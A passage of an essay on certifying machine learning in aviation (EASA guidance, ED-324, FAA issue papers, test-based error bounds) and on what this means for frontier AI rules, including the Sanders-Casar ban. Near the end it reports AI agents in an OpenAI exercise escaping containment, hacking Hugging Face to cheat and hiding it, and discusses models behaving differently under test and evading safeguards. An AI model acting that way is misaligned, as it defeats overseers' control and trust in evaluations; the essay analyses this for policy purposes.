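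measured error rate + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

With 100,000 test images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a single finished network gets a margin of

√(ln(1/0.05)/200,000) ≈ 0.0039,

or 0.39 percentage points. If it misses 1% of the aircraft in the test, its true rate is probably no worse than 1.4%. This is a useful result, and the developer doesn't have to understand the network to get it.

| What the developer measures | Number of candidates, M | Margin |
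|---|---|---|
| One finished network, on fresh images | 1 | 0.39 points |
| The best of 20 finished networks, on the same fresh images | 20 | 0.55 points |
| A network, on the images used to train it | 2^32,000,000 | 1,053 points |

The last row shows why the test images have to be fresh. Training picks one network from all those it could have produced, so they all count as candidates. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible versions. The resulting margin of 1,053 percentage points is useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. There are tighter formulas for training images, but a fresh test set is simpler and usually gives a smaller margin. Cima and colleagues accept that developers may evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that this needs careful control to keep the guarantee valid.

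Even the margin in the first row depends on treating the images as independent. At ten images a second, 100,000 images are less than three hours of video, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. If they come from 200 encounters, and the network tends to either detect an aircraft throughout an encounter or miss it throughout, the developer has closer to 200 independent tests, and the margin rises to 8.7 points. Tracking software that combines successive images can compensate when the network briefly misses an aircraft, but not when it never detects the aircraft against a dark hillside.

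The bound also applies only to the average error across all conditions. If low sun over snow makes up 0.5% of the test and the network misses every aircraft in it, the overall error rate rises by at most half a percentage point. The bound could be correct, yet the system would not work for a pilot flying over the Alps on a winter evening. Developers therefore need separate figures for the conditions that matter, each based on enough images.

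The bound doesn't apply outside the operational design domain. Cima and colleagues call the domain an "essential prerequisite" for any guarantee that the inputs in service resemble those the developers planned for. Their second project therefore looked at out-of-distribution detection, in which software flags images that differ too much from the training data so that the system can ignore the network's answer. This software also makes mistakes, which the developer has to measure.

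The EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, later funded work on these problems through the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which EASA managed. According to EASA (2024), the safety company Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years investigating how to show that data are representative, that a model generalises to new inputs, and that it withstands disturbances. They assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a generic sequence of development steps for putting the W into practice. EASA used the early findings in its 2024 guidance. The project gave developers methods to choose from, but EASA doesn't appear to have adopted any of them as the accepted way to establish a bound.

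### Concept papers and AI levels

EASA set out its expectations in a series of concept papers before it proposed any rules. The first, in December 2021, covered AI that assists people. Issue 2, in March 2024, added AI that works in a team with people. EASA stated in Issue 2 that the document was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

Some manufacturers had to follow EASA's 2021 concept paper for particular products, although EASA described it as preliminary. EASA prescribed the paper in a special condition, SC-AI-01, as a supplement to two general requirements for small aeroplanes, CS 23.2500 and CS 23.2510. Monzon Diaz explains that those requirements did not adequately cover machine learning, particularly its explainability and ethics. By May 2023 EASA was already using special conditions to apply its concept papers in certification projects.

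EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share work with people. In September 2026, it described the current levels, including Level 0 for background tasks, to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| AI level | Relationship with people | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting recorded flight data |
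| 1 | Helps a person take in information or make a decision | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Steering an aircraft along a taxiway while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing an aircraft with no pilot |

In its 2023 roadmap, EASA divided Level 3 by whether a person can override the system's decisions (3A) or not (3B). Levels 1 to 3 are separate from the DAL, aviation's integrity level, which depends on how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 display that leaves out a mountain could kill everyone on board, unlike a Level 3 system that adjusts the cabin lighting.

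Human involvement also determines how much explanation EASA expects. Engineers and investigators need enough information to find out why a model failed. Pilots need an explanation they can use in the time available, such as a highlight on an image showing what the system has detected. EASA accepts that nobody may be able to explain a complex network fully. The developer must then decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection, such as a run-time monitor with a conventional backup.

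In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal added Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules and facts. Interest in symbolic AI is partly a result of regulation, as EASA noticed that high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards systems based on written knowledge, which a reviewer can read.

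### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It wrote the NPA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The specifications turn much of the Issue 2 guidance into general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover Levels 1 and 2.

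The proposal doesn't yet tell a manufacturer exactly what to do for a particular kind of product. EASA intends to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation in a second proposal. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that the second proposal was still to come. EASA doesn't appear to have published the second proposal since. Until both proposals are final, applicants have to rely on the concept papers and on conditions that EASA sets for their projects.

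### ED-324, the unfinished joint standard

The joint committee's main task is a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. If regulators accept it as a means of compliance, it could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software, and developers could use one set of evidence in both Europe and the United States. The standard follows the same W-shaped development process as EASA's guidance. Once a network is ready to install, DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, apply as before.

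The committee had to decide which parts of a system the special rules should cover. It introduced the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models together with the data processing they need. In the traffic camera, this would include the code that crops and brightens each image before it reaches the network. That code may be conventional, but if it crops too tightly, the network will miss aircraft at the edge of the view, and testing the network by itself wouldn't reveal the problem.

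The first edition is deliberately narrow. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the August 2025 draft covered only models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. It left out information security and human factors, and went no higher than DAL C for aircraft, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems. Developers must first analyse what would happen if the function failed, and they cannot use the standard if the result calls for level A or B.

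The committee argued for learned software on the grounds that a model in service is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. In the same slides, it equated safety in machine learning with performing at agreed thresholds and accepting some error. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. Qualification therefore depends on who sets that rate and whether tests can measure it.

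SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but missed the publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as under development and called it the first international standard of its kind. *WG-114*, the working group's page on EUROCAE's website, still showed a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December 2026. So the scope is not final, and the limit of level C could in principle still change.

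EASA and the FAA take part in the committee, but each has reservations about the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried mainly about whether the standard would be ready in time for the European rules. EASA also wanted it to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems and to draw on a wide range of real projects. The FAA thought the standard focused too much on how developers build a model and too little on how well the finished model works.

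### The FAA's approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The agency wants to keep using existing procedures except where they clearly fall short, and to settle anything new through issue papers for individual products. It will begin with "learned" AI, which is frozen, before moving to "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It advises companies to start with less critical functions and gain experience where the risk is lower, for example on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

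Collins Aerospace followed this advice with a function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results in a white paper. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded their agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment.

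In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a business aviation conference that the network added no new capability. Ford said the aim was to test the certification process itself, which took more than a year of work with the FAA. The choice also made the evidence easier to produce. Unlike spotting an aircraft in a photograph, the task already had a conventional algorithm, which presumably gave engineers a reliable source of right answers for any combination of weight, wind and temperature.

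The FAA has since described to companies the characteristics of a finished model that it wants them to specify and measure. For an altitude network, the requirements might look like this:

- On the data the developers hold, its recommendation is within 1,000 feet of the old algorithm's in 99% of cases.
- On new flights, its average error stays below a stated limit, and the developers say how confident they are in that figure.
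- A change of one knot in the wind never moves the recommendation by more than 2,000 feet.
- The data cover every weight and temperature at which the aircraft may fly.
- The developers know what the network does when it receives a value outside those ranges.

A developer could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a network that fails one of these tests, which is why the FAA wants evidence about the network itself. At level D, tests can support most of what a developer needs to claim, so the FAA's preference fits the products it has seen so far. At level A, relying on tests would have the same limits as it does for all software.

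In practice the two authorities' requirements overlap considerably. EASA also requires performance tests, and the FAA also asks where the training data came from. But a company whose evidence satisfies one authority may still have to produce more for the other. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, fear that duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to use. They want the authorities to review some projects together and accept each other's findings under an existing safety agreement.

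### What authorities have approved

The Collins function is the clearest public case of an authority accepting machine learning in airborne equipment, but the FAA approved a method of showing compliance. Ford called the network Collins's first "certifiable" machine-learning component. It isn't clear from public sources whether any aircraft now carries a certified version.

Daedalean, which worked with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne, has been more ambitious. Its visual system warns pilots of other aircraft. The company told the magazine Vertical that it hoped to certify the "very first ML-enabled avionics" by the end of the year, but there seems to be no public record that it did. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals of any machine-learning system by the end of 2025. EASA listed guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent AI work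 for the September 2026 conference, but no approved product.

Other companies are further from approval. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for three functions in its autonomous flight software: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby said at the same conference as Ford that the company uses conventional methods for everything else. Joby had shown an aircraft stopping by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway, but that demonstration is far short of certification.

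No neural network has been publicly confirmed as certified at level C or above. Some approvals may be confidential, as the early approvals for multi-core processors were.

### Is the level C ceiling a ban?

ED-324 would give no help to a developer who wanted to use machine learning at level A or B. It does not prohibit such use, because it isn't published yet and companies need not follow it. The developer could still propose another means of compliance.

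Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it "will initially accept only applications" whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items. EASA also refuses to lower the level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system, which may limit how much a developer can gain by surrounding a network with conventional software. This position isn't law, and EASA intends to revisit it, but for now an applicant with a level A network would expect a refusal. That is closer to a ban than DO-178B's treatment of dynamic memory was. The FAA advises companies to start with less critical functions but doesn't seem to have announced a similar limit.

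The committee defends the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and EASA points to a lack of operational experience and accepted methods. The amount of testing each level would require partly supports them. On airliners, the failures associated with level C are allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours. By the formula for failure-free testing, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, which a developer might manage with recorded flights and simulation. Level B's rate of one in ten million would take 30 million hours, and level A's would take three billion. If test results are the best evidence available for a network, it is reasonable to set the ceiling about where testing becomes impractical.

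The ceiling probably excludes many of the functions for which manufacturers most want machine learning. An aircraft that lands without a pilot, for example, has to recognise the runway, and a mistake could destroy the aircraft. Experience at level D may not help much, because ten years of good advice about cruising altitudes would provide very little evidence about whether a network can find a runway in fog.

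Ford questioned whether machine learning needs its own form of assurance, arguing that engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique they used to build it. The principle is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. At level A, engineers judge conventional software largely by reading it and tracing it to its requirements, and they would need equally convincing evidence for a neural network.

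One attempt to supply it is an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The study describes a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras on its nose and both wings to line itself up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers. The study treats the system as level A for the purposes of the research.

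Paul and colleagues built a safety argument around three "Overarching Properties" instead of following a list of development steps. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for another means of compliance. The developer has to show that the stated requirements capture what people need (intent), that the system meets them in all foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything else the system does is harmless (innocuity). Innocuity is a particular problem for a network, which may have learned behaviour that nobody asked for, so the team wrote requirements for the surrounding system to control the risk of unpredictable outputs.

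The result outlines in detail what the developer of a hypothetical aircraft would have to prove. Paul and colleagues call it promising but acknowledge that it needs further work, and it isn't FAA policy. The joint committee hasn't announced any plan to raise its own limit. The committee intends to cover more techniques in a second edition of ED-324, beginning with reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE expects a preparatory report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

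## What the cases imply for rules on frontier AI

Aviation's level C ceiling for machine learning works only because engineers know what each function does and how bad its failure would be. Regulators cannot easily sort frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, this way because the same model may suggest recipes to one person and write power station software for another. Legislators have nevertheless proposed rules like those in older industries. Some of these rules would ban models with certain traits, and others would require developers to show that their models are safe enough.

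### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest American proposal in September 2026. Their bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most mental tasks or could plan and carry out an attack that destroyed humanity or took away its power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, but the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

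Whether any current model meets the first definition is debatable, but the bill also bans "precursors". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill, quotes its definition of a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, the deception entry could cover a poker program that bluffs.

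The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. So the bill combines a permanent ban with an approval system similar to the FDA's for the riskiest medical devices.

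In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term once and never defines it. For now, the first precursor is the closest thing to a legal text.

A British bill takes a similar approach. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would curb systems able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as well as their precursors.

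The American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Reason objects to this, but the objection is weak on its own because every standard for aircraft or railways also applies before anyone is hurt. The ban on precursors is unusual because it seems to give developers no way to argue that a particular system is safe. Under IEC 61508, an engineer who wants to use a "not recommended" technique can still make a case to the assessor.

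### Rules that ask for evidence

The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This threshold is almost the same as the one in the Sanders bill, but in Europe crossing it brings extra duties, and the developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They divide each risk into tiers, usually according to what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They then test the model and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its release. In most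 cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

The code is voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to show the Commission an adequate alternative, much as an aircraft manufacturer must if it doesn't follow DO-178C. Its main weakness is that each company proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. Waymo does the same with its driverless cars, but outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, and no similar comparison exists for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

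American legislators have drafted evidence rules too. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in a federal testing programme. A House discussion draft, summarised by Rep. Trahan's office, provides for written safety frameworks and "independent verification organizations". Neither proposal depends on deciding which traits lead to superintelligence.

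Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed stricter rules than the European code. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this waiting period a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,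 2026).

A waiting period gives evaluators time but doesn't produce evidence. If the law set no test for the model to pass, a company could wait 90 days and then continue. The government's power to block training therefore matters more than the length of the wait.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts the source of these ideas. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a fair reason to check who would benefit from each clause, but regulators have long relied on companies with something to sell. Thales helped the aviation authorities work out what to ask about multi-core processors, and Daedalean helped EASA do the same for neural networks.

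### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act has a separate set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run the water supply. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves most of the details to technical standards. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, authorities presume it meets the duties that standard covers.

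The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, a company that made hiring software would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant and hope that the authorities agreed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties until standards or other guidance were ready, with final dates in case the work took too long.

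The EU chose fixed dates instead. Duties for systems in listed fields such as hiring move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The missing standards were a major reason for the postponement, but several countries were also late in appointing authorities to enforce the Act, and companies had lobbied for relief. The postponement doesn't apply to the duties for general-purpose models.

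American railways had a similar problem in 2005, when nobody had validated the risk model intended for the new rule on signalling computers. The regulator issued the rule anyway and accepted other methods case by case. The EU's delay spares companies some guesswork, but job applicants wait 16 months longer for protection.

### One trait, three rules

A rule on the bill's first precursor, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, could be any of the three kinds found in older standards. The wordings below are invented, though the first is close to the bill's.

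| Kind of rule | Wording | Who has to prove what | What the developer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No one may develop, possess or deploy a system with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. | The government must prove that the system has this capacity. | Stops work, removes the capacity or disputes that it exists |
| Not recommended | Above a stated level of capability, it is not recommended to let a model change its successor's training without human approval of each change. A developer that does so shall agree its reasons with an independent assessor before training starts. | The developer must persuade the assessor. | Writes a justification and offers safeguards |
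| Evidence barrier | Before training a model, the developer shall show that qualified people have understood every change to the training method since the last assessed model. | The developer must produce the proof, and the government need not prove any danger. | Reviews every change, slows down or proposes other evidence |

The prohibition would be the hardest rule for the government to enforce, although it looks the strictest. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's help with research caused most of the acceleration. A prosecutor would have to convince a court that doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and the company's experts would argue that it doesn't. The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional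 ones. A company that tested for the trait and found it would therefore create evidence against itself, but a court might also consider it reckless not to test.

Under the second rule, much depends on the assessor. A strict assessor could turn the advice into a ban, and a company could look for a lenient one. Few people outside the AI companies know enough to judge a company's reasons, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside them.

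The evidence barrier would slow a company that automated its research, even though it doesn't mention AI. Suppose AI agents make 5,000 changes to a company's training code each week and a person needs half an hour to understand each one. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours a week, the work of about 70 full-time reviewers. If the agents made ten times as many changes, the company would need about 700 reviewers or have to discard most of the changes.

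The company might offer to review a random sample instead. If it reviewed 300 changes and found none harmful, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes were harmful. But 1% of 5,000 changes a week is 50, and one harmful change could be enough to disable a safeguard. The company could also ask the regulator to approve certain routine changes in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans.

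This third version would probably stay useful the longest, because it doesn't require anyone to define automation. But a tired reviewer can comply with it by signing a form without understanding the change, so someone would have to check the reviewers, perhaps by planting faulty changes and counting how many they catch.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A developer facing an evidence rule needs a way to organise its evidence, and several researchers have suggested the safety case, which developers of driverless cars already use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

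1. The model cannot cause a catastrophe, even if it tries.
2. It might be able to, but safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
3. It could get past the safeguards, but there are good grounds to trust that it won't.
4. A trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it will also stop holding soonest. Evaluators can show fairly convincingly that a model cannot write a working computer virus, but its successor may manage it a few months later. The second resembles a run-time monitor and has the same limits. A simple program can check an aircraft's height, but it cannot easily check whether 10,000 lines of new code contain a hidden flaw. The third needs methods for establishing what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, and aviation lacks the same methods for neural networks at level A. The fourth leaves the same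 problem to be solved for the adviser.

Safety cases also have critics in the industries that use them. Leveson (2011), a specialist in accident investigation, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. The Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, is an example. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, found that the people who had prepared a safety case for the aircraft not long before had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

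An independent team with the job of attacking the argument would help, and might have caught Boeing's mistake about the 787 battery.

### How far the comparison holds

Researchers were drawing lessons for AI from older industries well before the 2026 bills. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt (2020) asked whether competition was making aviation companies careless with AI and found little sign of it. Companies were adopting AI slowly, in an industry where rules are strict and people remember past accidents. But an airline can keep flying profitably with conventional software, while an AI company that falls behind may lose its customers, so AI companies are less likely to show the same restraint.

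In *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2023) based their proposal on the FDA. They argued that developers of the most capable models should have to prove safety at several stages, and that a regulator should be able to examine the evidence directly. This approach is hard to apply because the FDA judges a device for an intended use, and no trial like IDx-DR's could cover a model that people use for law, medicine, programming and companionship.

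In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from driverless cars. A developer would state the conditions in which its model is meant to work and assess the hazards under those conditions. This could work for a hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes. It is less help to the company that makes the model, because the model's selling point is that customers can use it for things the company never thought of.

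*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from nuclear power. Nuclear engineers break an accident into steps and multiply the probabilities. If a pipe bursts once in 100 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000 and the containment building leaks one time in 100, a release of radiation should happen about once in ten million years. People using the method have to write down how an accident could unfold, which is useful even if the numbers are rough.

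The result of multiplying failure rates is harder to trust for AI. Engineers can estimate how often pipes burst from past records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to estimate from. The safeguards may also fail for the same reason. A model capable enough to get round one safeguard is more likely to get round the next, so three safeguards that each fail one time in 100 might fail together far more often than once in a million. Knight and Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

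Frontier AI also has no agreed limit on the failure rate. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is very hard to demonstrate, but the target is known. For a frontier model, governments would first have to decide what counts as a failure, what unit of use to count failures against, and how many are tolerable.

Deliberate misuse weakens the comparison further. A cloud doesn't look for the one angle at which an aircraft's camera fails, but people do look for the one request that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests and an attacker tries 5,000 different phrasings. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one works is

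1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A failure rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't show how safe a model is against a determined attacker, and attackers can share a phrasing that works. A company that runs the model on its own computers can at least monitor accounts and block any that keep trying to get around its safeguards. If it has published the model's parameters, it can neither watch for attacks nor recall the model, whereas the FAA was able to ground the 787 on the day of the second battery failure.

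Detailed rules can also take too long to write. American and European regulators took almost ten years to get from their first position paper on multi-core processors to the FAA's official guidance. A company that released a new model every four months would release nearly 30 in that time. Rules on frontier AI can't depend on technical detail that arrives this slowly, but a general duty without detail creates the kind of uncertainty that made the EU postpone its high-risk duties.

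### The argument for a firm ban

Supporters of a ban argue that some mistakes would be impossible to correct. Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking in a personal capacity, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of current development. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, thought that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

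If frontier AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, much of the experience from other industries is a poor guide. Boeing redesigned the 787's battery after two failures that killed nobody, and Waymo changes its software after its cars make mistakes. Exemptions and pilot projects are useful because regulators can learn from small accidents, but this doesn't help if the first serious accident leaves no chance to apply the lessons.

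The second argument is that tests of frontier models are too weak to justify exceptions. When Senator Sanders announced the bill, he referred to an incident during an OpenAI safety exercise. More than a thousand AI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

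Standards for conventional software don't prepare an assessor for a model that behaves well because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but engineers had written that behaviour into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. A trained model may contain no such code. A rule that relies on evidence works only if the evidence is reliable, and a model that behaves differently under test can produce many misleading results.

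Supporters also expect companies to exploit any exception. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites companies' unkept promises to pause. Amodei has acknowledged that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. A company that stands to lose billions from a delay will find skilled people to argue for an exception, and the assessor may have only a week to read their argument.

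Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. That is true of new airliners and the riskiest medical devices. It is less true of American cars, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but they still face binding standards and recalls. The comparison supports compulsory rules and an authority to enforce them more than it supports a permanent ban, which is rare in those industries.

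### The argument against

Opponents of the bill complain most about its definitions. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI" and hack into computers, and the bill lists both abilities as precursors. An article in Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models the leading companies make now. The sponsors may want that, but Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs.

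Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. Their early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the bill they introduced, a system had to beat people at most tasks. Plenty of software might meet only the first definition, and a developer risking prison would need to know which applied.

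Thresholds based on computing power go out of date as algorithms improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, so a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 4 × 10²³, well under a threshold of 10²⁵. The regulator can lower the threshold, but it then starts to cover universities and small companies. DO-178B avoided this problem with dynamic memory because its test was whether anyone could verify the program's output, which is still a sensible test 34 years later.

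Another worry is that research would move abroad. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Amodei warns that holding back could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. President Trump, who opposes international control of AI, told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reports.

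A ban on developing superintelligence in the United States would not protect Americans from a system developed elsewhere. Product safety rules don't usually have this weakness. An aircraft that the FAA refuses to certify can't carry American passengers, no matter where it is built. The bill's sponsors recognise that a domestic ban has this limit, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Casar rejects the idea that the United States should wait for an agreement before it acts. A temporary pause would have smaller drawbacks than a permanent ban if other countries refused to join, because Congress could let it lapse.

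A ban would also give up benefits, including some improvements in safety. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes about a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A prediction like this is hard to weigh against a catastrophe that is equally hard to predict.

The figures for driverless cars are firmer. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have had about 840 more crashes that injured someone than its cars did over the same 271 million miles. If American regulators had kept neural networks off the road until ISO published its guidance on AI in December 2024, they would have prevented some of that benefit along with whatever harm the cars did. However, a single mistake by a robotaxi can harm only people nearby. The more harm a single failure of a frontier model could do, the less the cars' record supports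 allowing that model.
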